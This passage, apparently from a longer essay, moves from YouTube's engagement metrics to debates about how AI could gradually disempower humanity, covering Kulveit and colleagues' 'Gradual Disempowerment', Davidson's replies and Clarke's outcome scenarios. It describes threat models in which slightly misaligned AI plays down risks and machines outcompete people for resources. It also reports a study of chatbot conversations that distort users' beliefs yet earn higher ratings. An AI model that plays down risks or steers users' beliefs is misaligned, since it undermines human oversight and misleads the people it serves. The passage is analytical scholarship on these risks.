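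Watch time then became a target. John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018) recounts how YouTube's managers decided in 2012 to aim for a billion hours of viewing a day, about ten times the level then. They reached it in 2016. But people may spend hours on videos they later wish they hadn't watched, so YouTube also began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued" only if the viewer gives four or five stars, and it uses a program to predict the ratings of viewers who weren't asked.

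In a made-up example, each measure favours a different video:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Share of minutes rated 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank with a misleading title | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Conspiracy film | 40 | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| History lecture | 30 | 240 | 80% | 192 |

If the film's viewers had been believers who gave it five stars, it would have ranked highest on the last measure too, so surveys alone couldn't solve the problem. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. It had people judge sample videos and trained a program on their judgements. By the end of the year, the company said, Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching such videos when it recommended them from channels they didn't subscribe to.

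Outside researchers found a smaller improvement. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid collected recommendations for 15 months for *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). Recommendations of these videos fell sharply until the early summer of 2019, then rose again. By early 2020 they were about 40 percent less common than when YouTube announced the change. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). A small group who already held resentful views did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and they usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to anyone else. But the study has no data from before 2019, so it can't show whether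 YouTube's change was the reason.

Viewers had less success correcting the system themselves. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation tested the YouTube buttons that let people reject a recommendation. The most effective button, meant to stop recommendations from a channel, prevented only 43 percent of similar unwanted recommendations. The "dislike" button prevented 12 percent.

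This is fairly good evidence for Mau. YouTube replaced a harmful measure more than once on a system that a vast number of people used, and the first replacement reduced its views by a fifth. Nothing in the system blocked the changes. But YouTube had its own reasons to act, because viewers complained, journalists investigated and advertisers left. All its measures also reward giving people something to watch. No advertiser would leave because YouTube failed to make viewers wiser or give them more time with their friends, and none of these studies tested whether the changes did either.

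### When institutions no longer need people

The strongest argument that lock-in could happen without any machine seizing power is about what institutions would do if they no longer needed people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work and thought. They think this dependence does more to keep institutions serving people than most people realise.

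People have some protection today because businesses, states and even harmful ideologies depend on them. A café needs customers with money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards who will shoot when ordered. An ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. If AI could do all this work, each of these protections would weaken.

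Kulveit and colleagues' main example is the *rentier state*, a country that lives largely on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A country with strong institutions may therefore keep them even when it needs taxpayers less, though no country has ever stopped needing its people's work altogether.

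The loss of influence could be hard to see in ordinary statistics. Suppose people control 90 percent of an economy's resources and AI-run operations control the other 10 percent. If people's resources grow by 2 percent a year and those of the AI-run operations grow by 10 percent, then after 50 years people are 2.7 times as rich but control only 17 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy.

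People could use one institution to restrain another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and share out the money. Suppose an economy pays 60 in wages and 40 to owners, and AI then raises output to 1,000, all of which goes to the owners. A 10 percent tax would give the former workers 100, more than the 60 they earned before. But they used to have some power over the state because it needed their taxes, and now they would depend on its willingness to keep paying them.

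People may also hand over decisions because they like the results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm, so a company that relied on ratings would get no warning of the problem.

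### Replies to *Gradual Disempowerment*

The most detailed reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that people will still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn no wages of their own, all income will go to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. They will also decide which films and books sell. Since people imitate those who visibly do well, habits that ruin people's lives should become less common.

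Davidson thinks this leads to a few people holding nearly all the power, rather than to everybody losing it. He doubts that the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would let competition ruin them while truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. To reduce people's dependence on the state, he suggests that governments could give everyone capital once and require them to invest it and spend only the returns.

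Kulveit replied that ownership protects people only as long as the state enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Much of British government still acts in the king's name, and its tax office descends from medieval officials who collected customs for the crown, but the king no longer decides how to spend the money. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. The objection makes the example look more like an ordinary seizure of power than a gradual drift, though the example still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

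Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument. In his scenario, hundreds of companies and several blocs of countries compete by using AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, for example that AI deserves to inherit the world. They come to prefer AI that plays down the risks, and they treat warnings as attacks from the other side. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. The scenario resembles value capture because by the end few people want to turn back.

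Others doubt that people would accept this passively. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, strike, vote and change their minds, sometimes in anticipation of a new technology. Jedlička uses history to show that such reversals are possible, not to estimate how likely they are. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control, and sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would join forces against people. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require the machines to cooperate, because two rival armies can each replace their soldiers with machines independently.

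Davidson's reply seems strong against the claim that everybody would lose power, but weaker on society's direction. If a few hundred owners kept control, that direction would depend on what they valued. They might spend their wealth on universities and parks, or keep competing over a number, like Nguyen's captured academics.

### How bad would it be?

Clarke describes four worlds that could result if AI systems pursuing measurable goals had a permanent say in the future:

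| Compared with today | What happens |
|---|---|
| Much worse | People become far weaker than machines and slowly die out, as many insects are doing now |
| Worse | Nobody falls ill or ages, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds |
| Better | People keep some influence, but can use only 1 percent of the resources that humanity could have had in space |
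| Much better | People correct the machines' proxies along the way and lead fairly worthwhile lives, but still miss out on many of those resources |

Clarke thinks Christiano had the third of these worlds in mind, but sees no clear reason to consider it the most likely. Donald Hobson had expected only minor trouble from the AI he imagined in 2019, but when he considered much stronger systems, he argued for something closer to the first. He reasoned that almost any simple goal, pursued far enough, leads to a world with no people, because people exist only in a narrow range of conditions and a machine would have to aim for those. He allowed that humans might survive for decades before this happened.

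Whether the third world counts as a catastrophe depends on what we compare it with, and Neth's two measures of loss lead to different answers. If today's world is worth 10, the third world 50 and the best possible future 5,000, people gain 40 compared with today but lose 4,950 compared with what they could have had. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive might gladly accept that outcome, while someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live would consider it one of the worst losses imaginable.

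In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more extreme possibility. Digital minds compete for work, and the winners are those that give up play, hobbies and anything else that doesn't raise output. If consciousness turns out to be unnecessary for productive work, it may disappear as well. The economy could then be richer and more inventive than any in history, yet benefit no one. Bostrom calls this "a Disneyland without children". It is the most extreme version of the factories and widgets, since every product would be a means and no one would be left to have an end. Bostrom doesn't present it as a forecast, and nobody knows whether a highly capable mind can do without consciousness.

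If the machines were conscious, the judgement could be very different. Eli Tyre, commenting on Christiano's essay, thought it would matter enormously whether the AI systems were suffering or enjoying themselves. In a reply to Kulveit, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might even be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the aristocrats' loss of influence during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison works only if the machines can enjoy friendship, beauty and freedom, as the people who gained influence from the aristocrats could.
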